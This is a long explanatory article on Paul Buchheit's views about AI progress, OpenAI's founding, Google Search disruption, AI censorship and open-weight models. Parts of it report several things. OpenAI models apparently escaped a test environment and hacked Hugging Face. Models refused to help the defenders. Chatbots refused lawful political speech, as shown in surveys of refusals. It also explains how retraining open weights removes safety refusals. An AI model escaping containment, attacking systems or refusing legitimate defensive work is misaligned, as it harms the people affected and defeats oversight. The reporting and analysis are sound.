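# Paul Buchheit on AI progress, censorship and open models

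## Buchheit's career and his part in the founding of OpenAI

Paul Buchheit is an American software engineer and investor, best known for creating Gmail, Google's email service. He joined Google in June 1999 and left in 2006. He then co-founded FriendFeed, a service that gathered people's posts from different social networks into one stream. Facebook bought it in 2009, and in 2010 Buchheit became a partner at Y Combinator, which funds and advises very young startups. In that role he closely observed the beginnings of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

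Buchheit argues that AI is advancing fast and that its greatest danger lies in who controls it. By AI he mostly means large language models, the technology behind chatbots, which learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. He thinks these models are on the path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. He fears centralization, his word for control of AI by a government or a few large companies. He also objects to AI censorship, meaning refusals or slanted answers that, in his view, suppress lawful speech. Developers describe many of the same restrictions as safeguards.

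Buchheit's remedy is open source AI, a phrase he uses loosely for open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download, run and modify. Strictly, a model is open source only if its developer releases the code and enough about the training for others to rebuild it. Much of his case depends on how close open-weight models stay to frontier models, the most capable at a given time. He places on the opposing side the "doomers", a dismissive word for people who think AI may cause a catastrophe, and legislation such as SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have put safety duties and liability on developers of the largest models.

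He has made these arguments in short posts on X and in a few long interviews. The fullest is Lightcone's *Gmail Creator Paul Buchheit On AGI, Open Source Models, Freedom* (2024), an episode of Y Combinator's podcast from August 9, 2024. Two months earlier, the online magazine Pirate Wires (2024) had published a conversation with him, which survives at length in Mike Solana's *Paul Buchheit, Gmail's Architect*. He returned to the podcast in January 2025 for Lightcone's *AI Revolution* (2025), which the hosts taped at a retreat for some 300 AI founders. Solana edited his transcript by hand. The two podcast transcripts are machine-made, with wrong names and speaker labels that often change mid-sentence, so readers can tell who is speaking only from context. On the podcast, Buchheit talks with friends, fellow partners who invest in the same startups and mostly agree with him, and they don't press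 him very hard.

### From Gmail to Y Combinator

Buchheit liked open source before he became interested in AI policy. He told Solana that he discovered Linux, the free operating system whose code anyone may copy and change, in about 1993, and that he went to Google because it was a startup building on Linux. He said Google could not have existed without Linux, because it ran on clusters of cheap machines and could not have paid $2,000 per machine for Windows licenses.

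In 2001 Google asked Buchheit to build something for email. He made the first version in a day by loading his own mail into code he had been writing for Google Groups. Colleagues asked him to include their mail, then to let them reply, and he added features as they requested them. When Gmail launched in 2004, it offered 1,000 megabytes of storage, while its rivals offered two to four. Much of it ran inside the browser in JavaScript, a programming language that a senior engineer had told him could never scale. While working on Gmail, he also built the first prototype of AdSense, Google's system for placing ads on other people's websites.

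Google announced that Gmail would carry targeted advertising before most people could try the product, and the press reported that Google was reading people's email. Afterward, Buchheit says, the company added steps to its launch checklist to keep anything like Gmail from happening again. He concluded that every large organization fills up with "gatekeepers", who gain standing by preventing bad things without noticing that they also prevent good ones. This view informs everything he later says about AI.

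Buchheit is also associated with Google's old motto, "Don't be evil", though accounts of its origin differ. According to the podcast's description of the August 2024 episode, he came up with it. In another account, the engineer Amit Patel coined the phrase in 1999 and Buchheit proposed it at a meeting on company values in 2000. Both accounts can be true if "came up with" means that he got it adopted.

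His standing in the AI industry rests on this record as a builder and on his position at Y Combinator, not on research. That position gives him an unusual view of the industry. By August 2024 he estimated that about half of the firm's startups were building on OpenAI's technology. At the January 2025 retreat he put questions to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a former president of Y Combinator.

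### The spelling corrector

Buchheit had tried machine learning before he joined Google. He told Lightcone that around 1995 he wrote a small neural network, a program made of simple connected units that learns by adjusting the strength, or weight, of each connection. His network had three layers and perhaps a hundred weights, compared with up to trillions in today's models, and it learned to recognize letters drawn with keyboard characters.

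Buchheit's own bad spelling brought him back to the subject at Google. He read the logs of what people typed into the search box and saw that many others made spelling mistakes too. He remembers about a third of queries containing one, though Google gave a figure of one in ten nearly two decades after it introduced its first spell-check system. Users' spelling may have improved, or he may remember the share as higher than it was. He added a line to the results page that asked "Did you mean" and offered a correction.

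The first version used an existing spell-checking library and made some foolish suggestions. When a user typed TurboTax, the name of a tax program, it suggested "turbot axe" (a turbot is a kind of fish). Spell checkers of the time used a list of dictionary words and suggested the nearest ones by edit distance, the number of letters one must add, drop or change to turn one word into another. They treated a name like TurboTax as a misspelling because it wasn't on the list. As a stopgap, Buchheit added a statistical filter that removed the silliest suggestions.

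Buchheit knew Google could build a better spelling corrector because it had a copy of the web and billions of past queries to learn from. While he worked on one, he used the problem as an interview question. He says about 80 percent of the engineers he asked had no idea how to build a spelling corrector, and nearly all the rest gave mediocre answers. One candidate, Noam Shazeer, was further along than Buchheit, and Google hired him. Buchheit gave Shazeer all his code as a starter project, showed him how to run jobs on the company's machines and went away for Christmas. When Buchheit came back two weeks later, Shazeer had built the corrector that Google went on to use.

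The new system had no dictionary. It used the web and the query logs to predict the most likely correction. If "TurboTax" appears many thousands of times in that data, the program will leave it alone, and if a surname appears often enough, the program can correct a misspelling of it, which a dictionary of ordinary words would not allow. Shazeer's version could correct "Buchheit". This account broadly matches a biographical article, *Noam Shazeer*, according to which he joined Google in 2000 and improving the search engine's spelling corrector was one of his first major achievements there. In 2017 he was a lead author of "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, the design on which modern language models depend.

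Buchheit concluded from those years that enough data is the path to making machines intelligent, and that the alternative is to "iterate forever on little algorithms". The spelling corrector partly supports this. A few rules about English could never have covered every product and surname on the web, but the logs did. Someone still had to find the method, though. Buchheit and everyone else at Google had the same logs as Shazeer, and most of the engineers Buchheit interviewed could not see what to do with such data. He also tends to oversimplify the history. In the January 2025 episode he told Lightcone that everything in AI before about 2012 was "fake", although millions of people were already using the spelling corrector to good effect by then.

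### YC Research and OpenAI

Around 2012, Buchheit and his colleagues at Y Combinator became convinced by deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Programs were learning to play video games on their own and winning. Buchheit says AI had moved from the indefinite future to a more definite one.

By 2015 Y Combinator's partners were discussing what to do about AI. Altman, who then ran Y Combinator, had been hearing Elon Musk warn that AI might kill everyone and propose regulation. Altman asked Buchheit whether they should push for rules, and Buchheit advised building the technology themselves instead. Google had recently bought DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory, and already had the money, the data and most of the best researchers. Buchheit told Lightcone the worry was that AI would be developed "all locked up inside of Google". Researchers were expensive and no one could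 say when their work would bring in revenue, so the plan was a laboratory funded by donations, under the name YC Research, with results that Y Combinator's startups could build on. Altman raised money from Musk and others, including Paul Graham and Jessica Livingston, two of Y Combinator's founders, and recruited Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever to start the work.

Buchheit advised on the founding of OpenAI but was not a founder, and he is modest about his part in it. When a host said that he had interviewed many of the early researchers, Buchheit replied that he had interviewed only one, Sutskever, who became the laboratory's scientific leader.

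Lawsuits between Musk and OpenAI have since made many of the founders' emails public, and they broadly support Buchheit's account. On May 25, 2015, Altman emailed Musk to ask whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", according to the court file reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. He wrote that if AI was coming anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. A month later he sent a fuller plan. As The Verge (2026) summarizes it, a group of seven to ten people would start work in a spare Y Combinator building in Mountain View, and five people, including Altman and Musk but not Buchheit, would govern the laboratory. At the trial of Musk's suit in 2026, Brockman also said OpenAI was first meant to be a research arm of Y Combinator, according to The Verge's running coverage, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's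 battle*. An early fundraising email from Brockman listed Livingston among the donors.

The emails fit less well with Buchheit's account that the group faced a choice between building AI and regulating it. Altman seems to have wanted both. He promised in his May 2015 message that the project would "aggressively support all regulation", and in June he was planning to publish a letter on regulation once the laboratory was under way.

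Buchheit says that Y Combinator's part became less visible as Musk got more involved, and he recalls an email in which Musk told the others to "get rid of the YC stuff". He has the gist right, but Musk's actual words were milder. On November 20, 2015, in an exchange that OpenAI (2024) published, Altman proposed a Delaware nonprofit called "YC AI", with himself, Musk and Sutskever on the board. Musk answered that it should be "independent from (but supported by) YC", and he disliked the idea of paying staff partly in Y Combinator stock. Two days later he approved a draft of the public announcement, provided that it became more neutral and less "YC-centric". Buchheit probably had this second email in mind, since OpenAI released it in its first batch, in March 2024, five months before he spoke. When he said in 2025 that YC Research "got renamed" OpenAI, he left out the argument over who would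 control it.

Buchheit says that OpenAI used openness to recruit researchers, promising that their work would not disappear inside a corporation. That was indeed the pitch. But in January 2016, less than a month after the launch, Sutskever wrote to Musk, Altman and Brockman that as they came closer to building AI "it will make sense to start being less open". He added that sharing everything was the right course for the time being, for recruitment purposes. Musk replied "Yup". So the people in charge had already accepted in private that the openness that attracted staff would be temporary. Buchheit tells the story as though openness had been OpenAI's purpose, and for him it may well have been.

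Buchheit is more convincing about OpenAI's odds. In 2016 he called it "more of a crazy long shot" than Google had been when he joined, and in 2025 he called it a "loony moonshot", a small nonprofit that proposed to beat one of the richest companies in the world. Its funding supports his view: Fortune (2024) reported, from OpenAI's own figures, that as a nonprofit it raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from everyone else. In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that they could not yet build AI because they lacked key ideas, and that the field was "doing pretty badly with language". Work on language later saved the project. Buchheit remembers a long stretch of video games with no obvious payoff, and then a very excited Altman who wanted to show him GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI had trained to predict the next word.

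As evidence that OpenAI looked hopeless at the start, Buchheit cites an email in which Musk gave it a 0% chance, but Musk wrote that email in December 2018, ten months after he had left the board. He meant OpenAI's chance of mattering next to Google unless its execution and resources changed dramatically, and he said in the same email that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". The 0% estimate came from this later quarrel about money. On launch day in 2015, Musk had told the new staff that they were badly outgunned and that he liked the odds, though a founder's welcome note is not a sober forecast either.

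OpenAI set up a profit-making arm in March 2019 to raise that money. In November 2023 its board abruptly fired Altman. Brockman, its chairman until then, said publicly that he was shocked (O'Brien, 2023, *OpenAI's ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman*). Altman was back in charge within days.

By the time of the August 2024 interview, OpenAI was selling access to frontier models without releasing their weights, much as its founders had once feared Google would. Buchheit did not fault the company for this. He said that even if OpenAI vanished tomorrow, it had done the most important part of its job by bringing AI to public attention with ChatGPT. Five months later he counted about six competing models on the market, including an open model from Meta, and called this the best outcome he and his colleagues could have hoped for in 2015.

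## His forecasts about Google Search and AGI

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. The next day, Buchheit wrote in a Twitter thread that Google "may be only a year or two away from total disruption". The press soon covered the thread. *Gmail creator predicts A.I. bots like ChatGPT will destroy search engines* (Hearing, 2023) quoted it under a headline that omitted the "may" and set the timeframe at two years.

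His reasoning was mostly about money. Google earns most of its revenue from the search results page, where it places ads among the links. AI can answer a question directly, so people will stop needing that page. Buchheit argued that even if Google catches up on AI, it can't make full use of it without destroying the most valuable part of its business.

He also predicted that the browser's address bar would replace the results page by becoming an AI that "autocompletes my thought/question as I type it" and gives the best answer, which might still be a link to a website or a product. The AI would use the old search engine in the background to gather information and links, then summarize them as a professional researcher would, but instantly. Buchheit compared the change to the decline of the Yellow Pages, the business directories that people gave up once they had Google. BGR was skeptical that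 results pages would disappear any time soon, since people like to open several reviews of a film or scroll through a range of products before they choose.

In August 2024 Buchheit gave Lightcone a fuller account of why Google had been slow with AI, though he pointed out that he was judging from outside. He thought much of the trouble began around 2015, when Google reorganized under a parent company, Alphabet, and its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, were stepping back. From then on, he said, the company cared more about protecting its search monopoly. Any search company faces a conflict between profit and good answers, because people click on more ads when the results are worse. Buchheit recalled that the founders had noted this conflict in their original 1998 paper on Google. They wrote there that the better a search engine is, the fewer ads people need to find what they want. AI makes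 the conflict worse, since someone who gets the right answer at once has no reason to look at a page of ads.

Buchheit gave even more weight to Google's fear of regulators and of offensive output. He thought the founders could have overruled all this caution, and that Google would never have launched its AI without ChatGPT. The business explanation is plausible, but the delay alone can't confirm it, because a company that thought chatbots too unreliable for its search page would also have waited. Google's revenue after it put AI into search is a better test.

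### What happened to Google Search

Buchheit was wrong about the timing. Alphabet's annual reports show search revenue of about $162 billion in 2022 and $198 billion in 2024, the year his two-year window ended. In the third quarter of 2026, Google earned $63.35 billion from search and related ads, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). That is about 60 percent more than in the same quarter of 2022, which is hard to reconcile with total disruption.

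Buchheit was right that search earned most of Google's money. It brought in about 57 percent of Alphabet's revenue in 2022. Landymore (2026) noted in *Google’s Embrace of AI Is Backfiring Spectacularly* that the share fell below half for the first time in the third quarter of 2026. It fell mainly because Google's cloud business, which rents out computing power, had doubled in a year, not because search collapsed as Buchheit had predicted. If cloud revenue had grown by 12 percent, as search revenue did, search would still have made up about 56 percent of the total.

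AI answers have spread widely without replacing the results page. Google now puts AI Overviews, short generated summaries, above the links on many searches, and offers AI Mode, which answers in a conversation. AI Overviews had about 2.5 billion monthly users by late October 2026 and AI Mode about 1 billion, according to Newsroom America's *Google and Reddit Both Stumble as AI Search Eats the Web's Traffic* (2026). Google's separate chatbot app, Gemini, had also reached 1 billion users. Altman said in October 2025 that more than 800 million people were using ChatGPT every week.

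Both of Google's features work much as Buchheit described: a search engine finds the pages and a model summarizes them. He expected this to eliminate the page that carries the ads, but people still click on the ads. Google's paid clicks rose 8 percent and the price per click rose 4 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). Together, these increases roughly match the 12 percent growth in search revenue. The Yellow Pages comparison fails at the same point, because the publishers of those directories didn't own the search engine that replaced them, whereas Google owns both the old product and one of the leading new ones.

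For a long time, Buchheit also seemed to be wrong that Google would harm itself by using AI. Search revenue grew 19 percent in the first quarter of 2026, and Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet, said people loved the AI features and were coming back to search more (Pichai, *Q1 2026 earnings call*, 2026). Growth was still 17 percent in the second quarter (Pichai, *Q2 2026 earnings call*, 2026), but then it dropped to 12 percent. Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, told analysts this was partly because AI Mode makes less money than traditional search. According to TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10%* (2026), he also blamed currency movements and changes in advertisers' spending, and Google did not reveal how much less AI Mode earns.

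A product that earns less per query can still add to revenue. Schindler said most AI Mode queries are "incremental", meaning they add to the searches people would have made anyway. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 of every 100 AI Mode queries are extra and 40 replace ordinary searches. Google loses what those 40 would have earned and gains what all 100 earn in AI Mode, so its revenue rises if an AI Mode query earns more than 40 percent as much as an ordinary one. Buchheit's argument leaves out the extra queries. But the searches that AI Mode replaces may be the ones advertisers would have paid most for, and some advertisers are already leaving. Landymore mentions a marketer who cut one client's monthly spending on search ads from $2,000 to $500 within a year and moved the money to streaming services and Reddit.

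On October 29, 2026, the day after Alphabet reported these results, its shares fell 12.6 percent, their worst day since the company went public, and it lost about $500 billion in market value. Four out of five stocks in the S&P 500 rose that day, according to Fortune's *Alphabet’s stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026). Newsroom America attributes the fall largely to the cost of building AI infrastructure, so it does not clearly show Buchheit's disruption arriving late. Alphabet had brought in about $42 billion in cash during the quarter and spent about $51 billion on data centers, chips and other equipment. Investors had expected a shortfall of about $2.7 billion, not $9.1 billion, according to AI For Humans' *Is This The "AI Bubble" Finally Popping?* (2026), which names AI Mode's effect on search ads as a second cause.

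Academics disagree about Google's prospects. In Marketplace's *Here's why Alphabet stock plummeted today* (2026), Chirag Shah of the University of Washington said that Google was "cannibalizing its own product" because somebody else would if it didn't. Tom Davenport of Babson College called the sell-off an overreaction and expected Google to find a way to make money from AI search, as it usually has.

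Buchheit identified a real conflict but greatly overestimated how quickly and severely it would hurt Google. After nearly four years, it has slowed search revenue growth. He also underestimated Google's willingness to accept lower earnings per query to keep its users. Some websites that depended on Google's links have fared worse. Reddit said in October 2026 that its traffic from search had fallen meaningfully and that its daily users might decline by a low double-digit percentage by the fourth quarter.

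### Prediction and patterns

Buchheit's forecast about Google required only that AI become good at answering questions, but he also makes the larger claim that large language models are on the path to AGI. He told Lightcone that predicting the next word is much harder than it sounds, though people still dismiss the models as "just predicting the next word". A prompt can describe any situation, so a program that could continue every prompt correctly could predict anything. To do that, Buchheit says, it must build some model of reality, or at least of reality as it appears in text, which he called a strange thing to grow up on.

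This is most convincing for text that no one can continue by habit. Anyone can guess the word after "once upon a", but to name the culprit at the end of an unfamiliar detective story, a program has to keep track of who was where and who had a motive. During training, a model first learns the easy associations between words. After that, it can reduce its errors further only by capturing something about what the words describe.

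Still, Buchheit goes too far when he says the model must "necessarily" do this. Google's spelling corrector could predict that someone meant TurboTax without any notion of taxes. A large model might likewise predict well using many shortcuts that don't form a coherent picture of the world. Giving it problems that the shortcuts don't cover would test whether it relies on them.

*When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes one. A routine upgrade at the company began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little more than some text about the incident. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging flag responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two to three days. Claude probably needed some working model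 of the system to do this. But developers now also train models by rewarding them for completing tasks, so the episode doesn't show that next-word prediction is enough by itself.

Buchheit also believes that intelligence "all just comes down to patterns". He describes neural networks as huge engines for recognizing and generating patterns and thinks human intelligence is the same kind of thing. This view explains his confidence in the current generation of AI, but it adds little to his argument. Almost any mental achievement counts as a pattern if the word is used broadly enough, and he doesn't say what wouldn't count as one.

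### Money that brings in more money

Buchheit's main reason for expecting steady progress is economic. AI used to be a research project that took in a lot of money and gave little back. Now, he says, investment produces more impressive results, which attract more investment. He compares this to a nuclear reaction that "goes critical". Two pieces of plutonium are merely warm when apart but explode when put together. The reaction grows exponentially if each atom that splits causes more than one other to split on average, and dies out if it causes fewer than one. Buchheit thinks the internet passed a similar point in the mid-1990s.

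Spending has kept growing since he said this. Alphabet's capital spending more than doubled in a year, to $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026. AI For Humans, citing TechCrunch, reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend over $740 billion in 2026. Alphabet is also earning some of this money back, as Google Cloud's quarterly operating income rose from $3.59 billion to $11.12 billion in a year.

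Unlike plutonium, though, investment depends on confidence in the future. Of those four companies, only Microsoft brought in enough cash to cover its spending in the latest quarter, and the biggest tech companies had borrowed about $326 billion during the year. AI For Humans concludes that there is an AI investment bubble but adds that the technology behind a bubble can be real. If lenders lose patience, Buchheit's cycle could slow even while the models keep improving.

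His analogy better fits another feedback loop, in which AI does the work of improving AI. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its systems, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic also tests how much each new model can speed up a small AI training program. The speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times by April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. People still choose most of the problems and decide which results to trust, so the loop is not yet closed. It would go critical, in Buchheit's sense, if each generation of models sped up work on the next by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of that work.

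### LeCun's objection and the missing pieces

One of the hosts asked Buchheit why, if all this is so clear, the AI researcher Yann LeCun, then at Meta, kept arguing that language models were not the path to AGI. Buchheit said that was a question for LeCun, whom he likes for favoring open source.

LeCun has made two main arguments in talks and interviews. The first is that text leaves out most of what a child learns by looking at the world and acting in it. Buchheit partly concedes this when he calls text a strange thing to grow up on. The second is that errors accumulate when a model writes one word after another. If each word has a probability *e* of putting the answer permanently off course, an answer of *n* words stays on course with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. If *e* is 1 percent, a 100-word answer has a 37 percent chance of staying on course, and a 500-word answer has less than a 1 percent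 chance.

The formula holds only if the model can't notice and correct its mistakes. Models now routinely do so, and they complete software tasks that take a person many hours, which would be almost impossible if every mistake ruined the result. LeCun's point about text is harder to dismiss, but progress has continued so far.

Buchheit admits that AGI has "missing pieces", but he expects developers to add them one at a time. In August 2024 he said ChatGPT was running on "stream of consciousness", answering questions that no human could answer without stopping to think. He saw an obvious next step in giving the model time to plan and consider different options. About five weeks later OpenAI released o1, a model trained to work through a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and other leading developers soon followed. Buchheit was right, but the forecast wasn't daring, since he said people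 were already working on it.

He made a riskier forecast in a remark about startups. The hosts described founders who broke a job into small steps and wrote a separate instruction for each, which one host called a hack. Buchheit said AI would take over more of that work as it became more intelligent. This has largely happened in software. Anthropic reports that its engineers can now give Claude a loosely defined problem and a goal, and Claude works out the method.

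### The 2033 forecast

Buchheit's boldest forecast is that by 2033 an AI could watch someone who works entirely through a laptop, a camera and a keyboard, learn their patterns and "essentially deep fake that employee". Someone on a video call with that colleague might really be talking to an AI. He made the prediction in a post on Bookface, Y Combinator's internal network. On the podcast he said that within ten years AI could transparently replace people in most jobs of this kind. He added that he was describing a capability and that things might not happen this way. Employment figures are therefore only an indirect test of the forecast, because companies may be slow to use AI or may use it to get more work out of the same staff.

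According to Anthropic, its best model in March 2024 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. A year later the figure was an hour and a half, and a year after that it was 12 hours. The length of tasks that models can complete has recently been doubling about every four months. If that continued, they would be able to complete tasks that take a person a working year, about 2,000 hours, in the second half of 2028, five years before Buchheit's date.

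That extrapolation overstates the models' abilities in some ways. METR, the independent evaluator behind the measurements, normally reports the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, and colleagues would soon notice an employee who failed at half their assignments. Software is also unusually well suited to AI, because running a program shows whether it works. Even there, Claude failed at about one in four of Anthropic's most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, though its success rate had risen 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 percent. Anthropic also finds that Claude is much weaker at choosing goals than at reaching them.

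Engineering at the company is a screen-based job that AI has already changed. The engineers still have their jobs, but much of their work is now directing Claude and reviewing what it writes, and one employee had not written any code for about five months. On this evidence, 2033 looks like a reasonable date for the capability, and perhaps a late one. But AI is getting there differently from how Buchheit imagined. Claude learned programming in general, rather than by watching one engineer and copying their habits, and it can do the work for people it has never observed.

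Buchheit asked what would happen to the people whose work AI could do. He had no plan for them and distrusted anyone who claimed to have one. He said the outcome depends on who holds the power, and that if a few institutions control AI, they will soon conclude that they don't need all these humans.

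## AI censorship and the case for open models

Buchheit wants AI's power spread among individuals, and he sees open models as the way to do it. He makes this argument in both of his 2024 interviews. He calls AI the most powerful technology people have ever invented and told Solana that only fire compares with it. He says its power will go either to a government and a few large companies or to individuals. If a few institutions hold it, he argues, everyone else will lose agency, the ability to act on their own judgment. He also argues that because people will increasingly think with AI's help, whoever decides what a model may say will partly decide what people can think.

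Buchheit told Lightcone that free speech is "meaningless if I don't have the freedom of thought to even compose" the ideas. The investor Marc Andreessen had similarly warned in June 2023 against letting "thought police" suppress AI, as Gordon (2023) reported in *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen*.

Buchheit calls open source a "litmus test" for freedom, because no one can impose rules on a model that people may download and change. His example is Linux, where anyone who dislikes the people in charge can start their own version. He praised open source to Solana as "uncontrollable". He also distinguishes two meanings of democracy, majority rule and making something available to everyone. He prefers the second, and hopes to "democratize intelligence" so that everyone has the equivalent of an IQ of 250.

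Gmail, Buchheit's best-known product, is a problem for part of this argument, because people gained agency from it even though a large company controls it. Google owns Gmail and its users can't inspect or alter it, yet it gave them abilities they hadn't had before. Buchheit could fairly reply that an email service carries whatever its users write, while a chatbot helps with the writing and can refuse. But his case would then depend on what chatbots actually refuse or distort.

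### Google's restrictions and the Gemini images

Most of Buchheit's examples come from Google. He told Lightcone that the company made its researchers rename an early chatbot, LaMDA, because it originally had a human name. He said Google also barred them from generating pictures of people with its image model, even for internal use. Buchheit had left Google long before, so he knew this secondhand. He said that once OpenAI had taken the criticism for releasing a chatbot that said offensive things, Google could release a "sanitized" one that "prohibits the existence of white people or whatever".

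The joke refers to February 2024, when users of Gemini, Google's chatbot, found that it drew America's Founding Fathers and the pope as people of color (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*). *AI Contracts Woke Mind Virus* (Wolfe, 2024) reports that Gemini would draw a Black or Hispanic scientist but not a white one. Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, said Google had designed the tool to reflect its users around the world. He thought this was right for open-ended requests, such as a person walking a dog, but said historical subjects needed more nuance. On February 22, a day after the complaints spread, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people while it worked on a fix.

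Paul Graham called the pictures a "self-portrait of Google's bureaucratic corporate culture", which is close to Buchheit's view of gatekeepers. Andreessen wrote that "draconian censorship" in commercial AI was only beginning and would get "much, much more intense".

Gemini changed what people had asked for without telling them, which is worse than refusing. The result was so absurd that users noticed at once, and Google backed down without a new law or a competing open model forcing it to. A subtler slant in a written answer could last much longer. But closed models don't all have the same slant. Wolfe cites a test by the producer Maxim Lott in which the least biased models were Anthropic's Claude, which is closed, and Meta's Llama, which has open weights.

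### Private rules and measured refusals

One objection to the word "censorship" is that a company's product choices are not state control. The First Amendment restrains the government, not Google, and a user who dislikes one chatbot can try another. Buchheit replies with the example of the Covid pandemic, when, he says, "we weren't allowed to talk about where it came from". He told Solana that a "network of control" had enforced this on social media. Someone labels the lab-leak theory racist, advertisers such as Disney don't want to appear beside it, and the platforms remove it, so each company seems to have decided independently.

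He offers no evidence that anyone coordinated this, and he exaggerates. Facebook removed claims that the virus was man-made from February to May 2021, but people could still argue about its origin in newspapers and on other sites. Still, companies that fear the same advertisers and regulators can end up with the same rules without coordinating, in which case switching chatbots may not help.

In Big Think's *Even AI is self-censoring. Here’s why that matters*, the free-speech scholar Jacob Mchangama describes testing how often popular chatbots refuse lawful requests, using 268 prompts on controversial subjects. Some prompts asked for a Facebook post for or against letting trans people compete in women's sports. Others asked for an argument that Covid escaped from a laboratory, which is also Buchheit's example. Most of the chatbots refused often. When Mchangama's team repeated the test a year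 later, most had become less restrictive, the opposite of what Andreessen had predicted. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, was the exception, especially on subjects sensitive in China.

*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) reports a more recent test by the Oversight Board, the body that reviews Meta's content decisions. The Board asked ten models from American and Chinese developers for flyers and poems criticizing governments and their leaders. The models refused 14 percent of requests about places that allow such criticism and 34 percent about places that restrict it. The Board sent its requests from Australia, so the refusals were not required by the user's local law. Some refusals cited a general policy against criticizing named leaders, but the same models wrote the same flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles. The Board used few prompts and could not tell whether training data, safety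 training or deliberate restrictions caused the difference.

The two studies partly support Buchheit. Chatbots do refuse requests for lawful political speech, and the products that companies build on them may pass on these refusals without users knowing. But he expected that pressure from American regulators and activists would silence people, and the clearest pattern now is that chatbots protect authoritarian rulers from criticism.

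Open weights do not solve this automatically. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Meta's open-weight Llama 4 Maverick refused every request for a flyer against Xi Jinping or the kings of Thailand and Cambodia, but agreed to every one about Trump, King Charles and Turkey's president. A protester who downloads the model gets the same refusals unless someone retrains it.

### xAI and Grok

Buchheit praised xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, for its mission to be "maximally truth seeking", though he said it hadn't released a great product yet. Its chatbot, Grok, has a poor record by that standard. In February 2025, users discovered that Grok had been instructed to ignore sources accusing Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee and said the company had removed the instruction. That May, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated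 questions, and xAI blamed an unauthorized change to its instructions.

In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler on X after xAI had instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and the company apologized. Users also found that a new version sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. A model that refuses less is not necessarily more truthful. Grok supports Buchheit's fear of concentrated control more than his faith in xAI, since a few lines of hidden instructions changed its answers to millions of people.

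### Between lockdown and full release

Developers have options between the locked and free models that Buchheit contrasts. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers, programs that flag requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or copying the model. According to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy group, a less powerful model answers those requests, and Anthropic tells the user when this happens. The full model answers all other requests. The classifiers would not flag a political essay, so they restrict thought far less than the rules Buchheit describes.

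Later events support him, though. Three days after the launch, Anthropic shut Fable 5 down because the US government, citing national security, had ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals. The shutdown was temporary, but it showed that a government can cut off a closed model by ordering one company to act, whereas it could not have recalled weights that people had already downloaded.

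Safeguards can also hinder people defending against cyberattacks. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. When Hugging Face tried to fight off the attack, models from OpenAI and Anthropic refused to help because of their security guardrails. Hugging Face's team turned to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to *High-Stakes Battle Over China Policy & Open Source AI* (Weber and Renbarger, 2026).

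The main objection to open weights is that users can remove the safeguards. A developer teaches a chatbot to refuse by adjusting its weights after the main training. Anyone who has the weights can train the model further, on examples in which it complies, until most refusals disappear. This takes far less data and computing power than building the model did. The developer cannot detect this, close the user's account or withdraw the model.

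The same technique can remove censorship. In February 2025 Perplexity, an AI search company, released a version of a DeepSeek model that it had retrained to answer questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. A developer who releases weights that can be changed this way can't stop someone else from removing the model's refusals to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

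Supporters of open weights accept that modified copies are hard to trace. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from technology companies and investors, argues in response that defenders need models as good as the attackers' and that outsiders can find flaws in an open model. In *AI #179 Part 2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies that this mostly applies to ordinary open-source software. Programmers can find and fix mistakes by reading code, but no one can read a model's weights that way, and releasing a corrected version doesn't change the copies attackers already have.

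How much this matters depends on the kind of misuse. Defenders can use a model to find and fix weaknesses in software before attackers exploit them, if they move quickly. A vaccine against a new pathogen takes much longer to produce and distribute than a software fix. Buchheit agrees that AI is "truly dangerous" but argues that centralizing it makes it more so. He says little about someone using an open model to make a weapon, where his argument is weakest. His argument about free thought justifies letting people compose any lawful opinion, but it doesn't show that every developer should publish the weights of a model that can design a pathogen.

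By January 2025 he was describing freedom in less absolute terms. He told Lightcone that the best chance of preserving it was "choice and competition", even though most of the competing models he had in mind were closed. On that view, closed models also protect freedom as long as no single company dominates, and open models are a safeguard in case the closed ones start imposing the same rules.

### The cost of building a frontier model

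In the August 2024 interview, a host asked Buchheit who would supply large open models if they cost a billion dollars to train and Meta stopped giving them away. Buchheit called this an unanswered question and one of his fundamental concerns. He said the technology is inherently centralizing if AGI needs "a trillion dollar cluster" of computers. Even a country with perfect freedom of speech could then have only three or four organizations able to build the best models.

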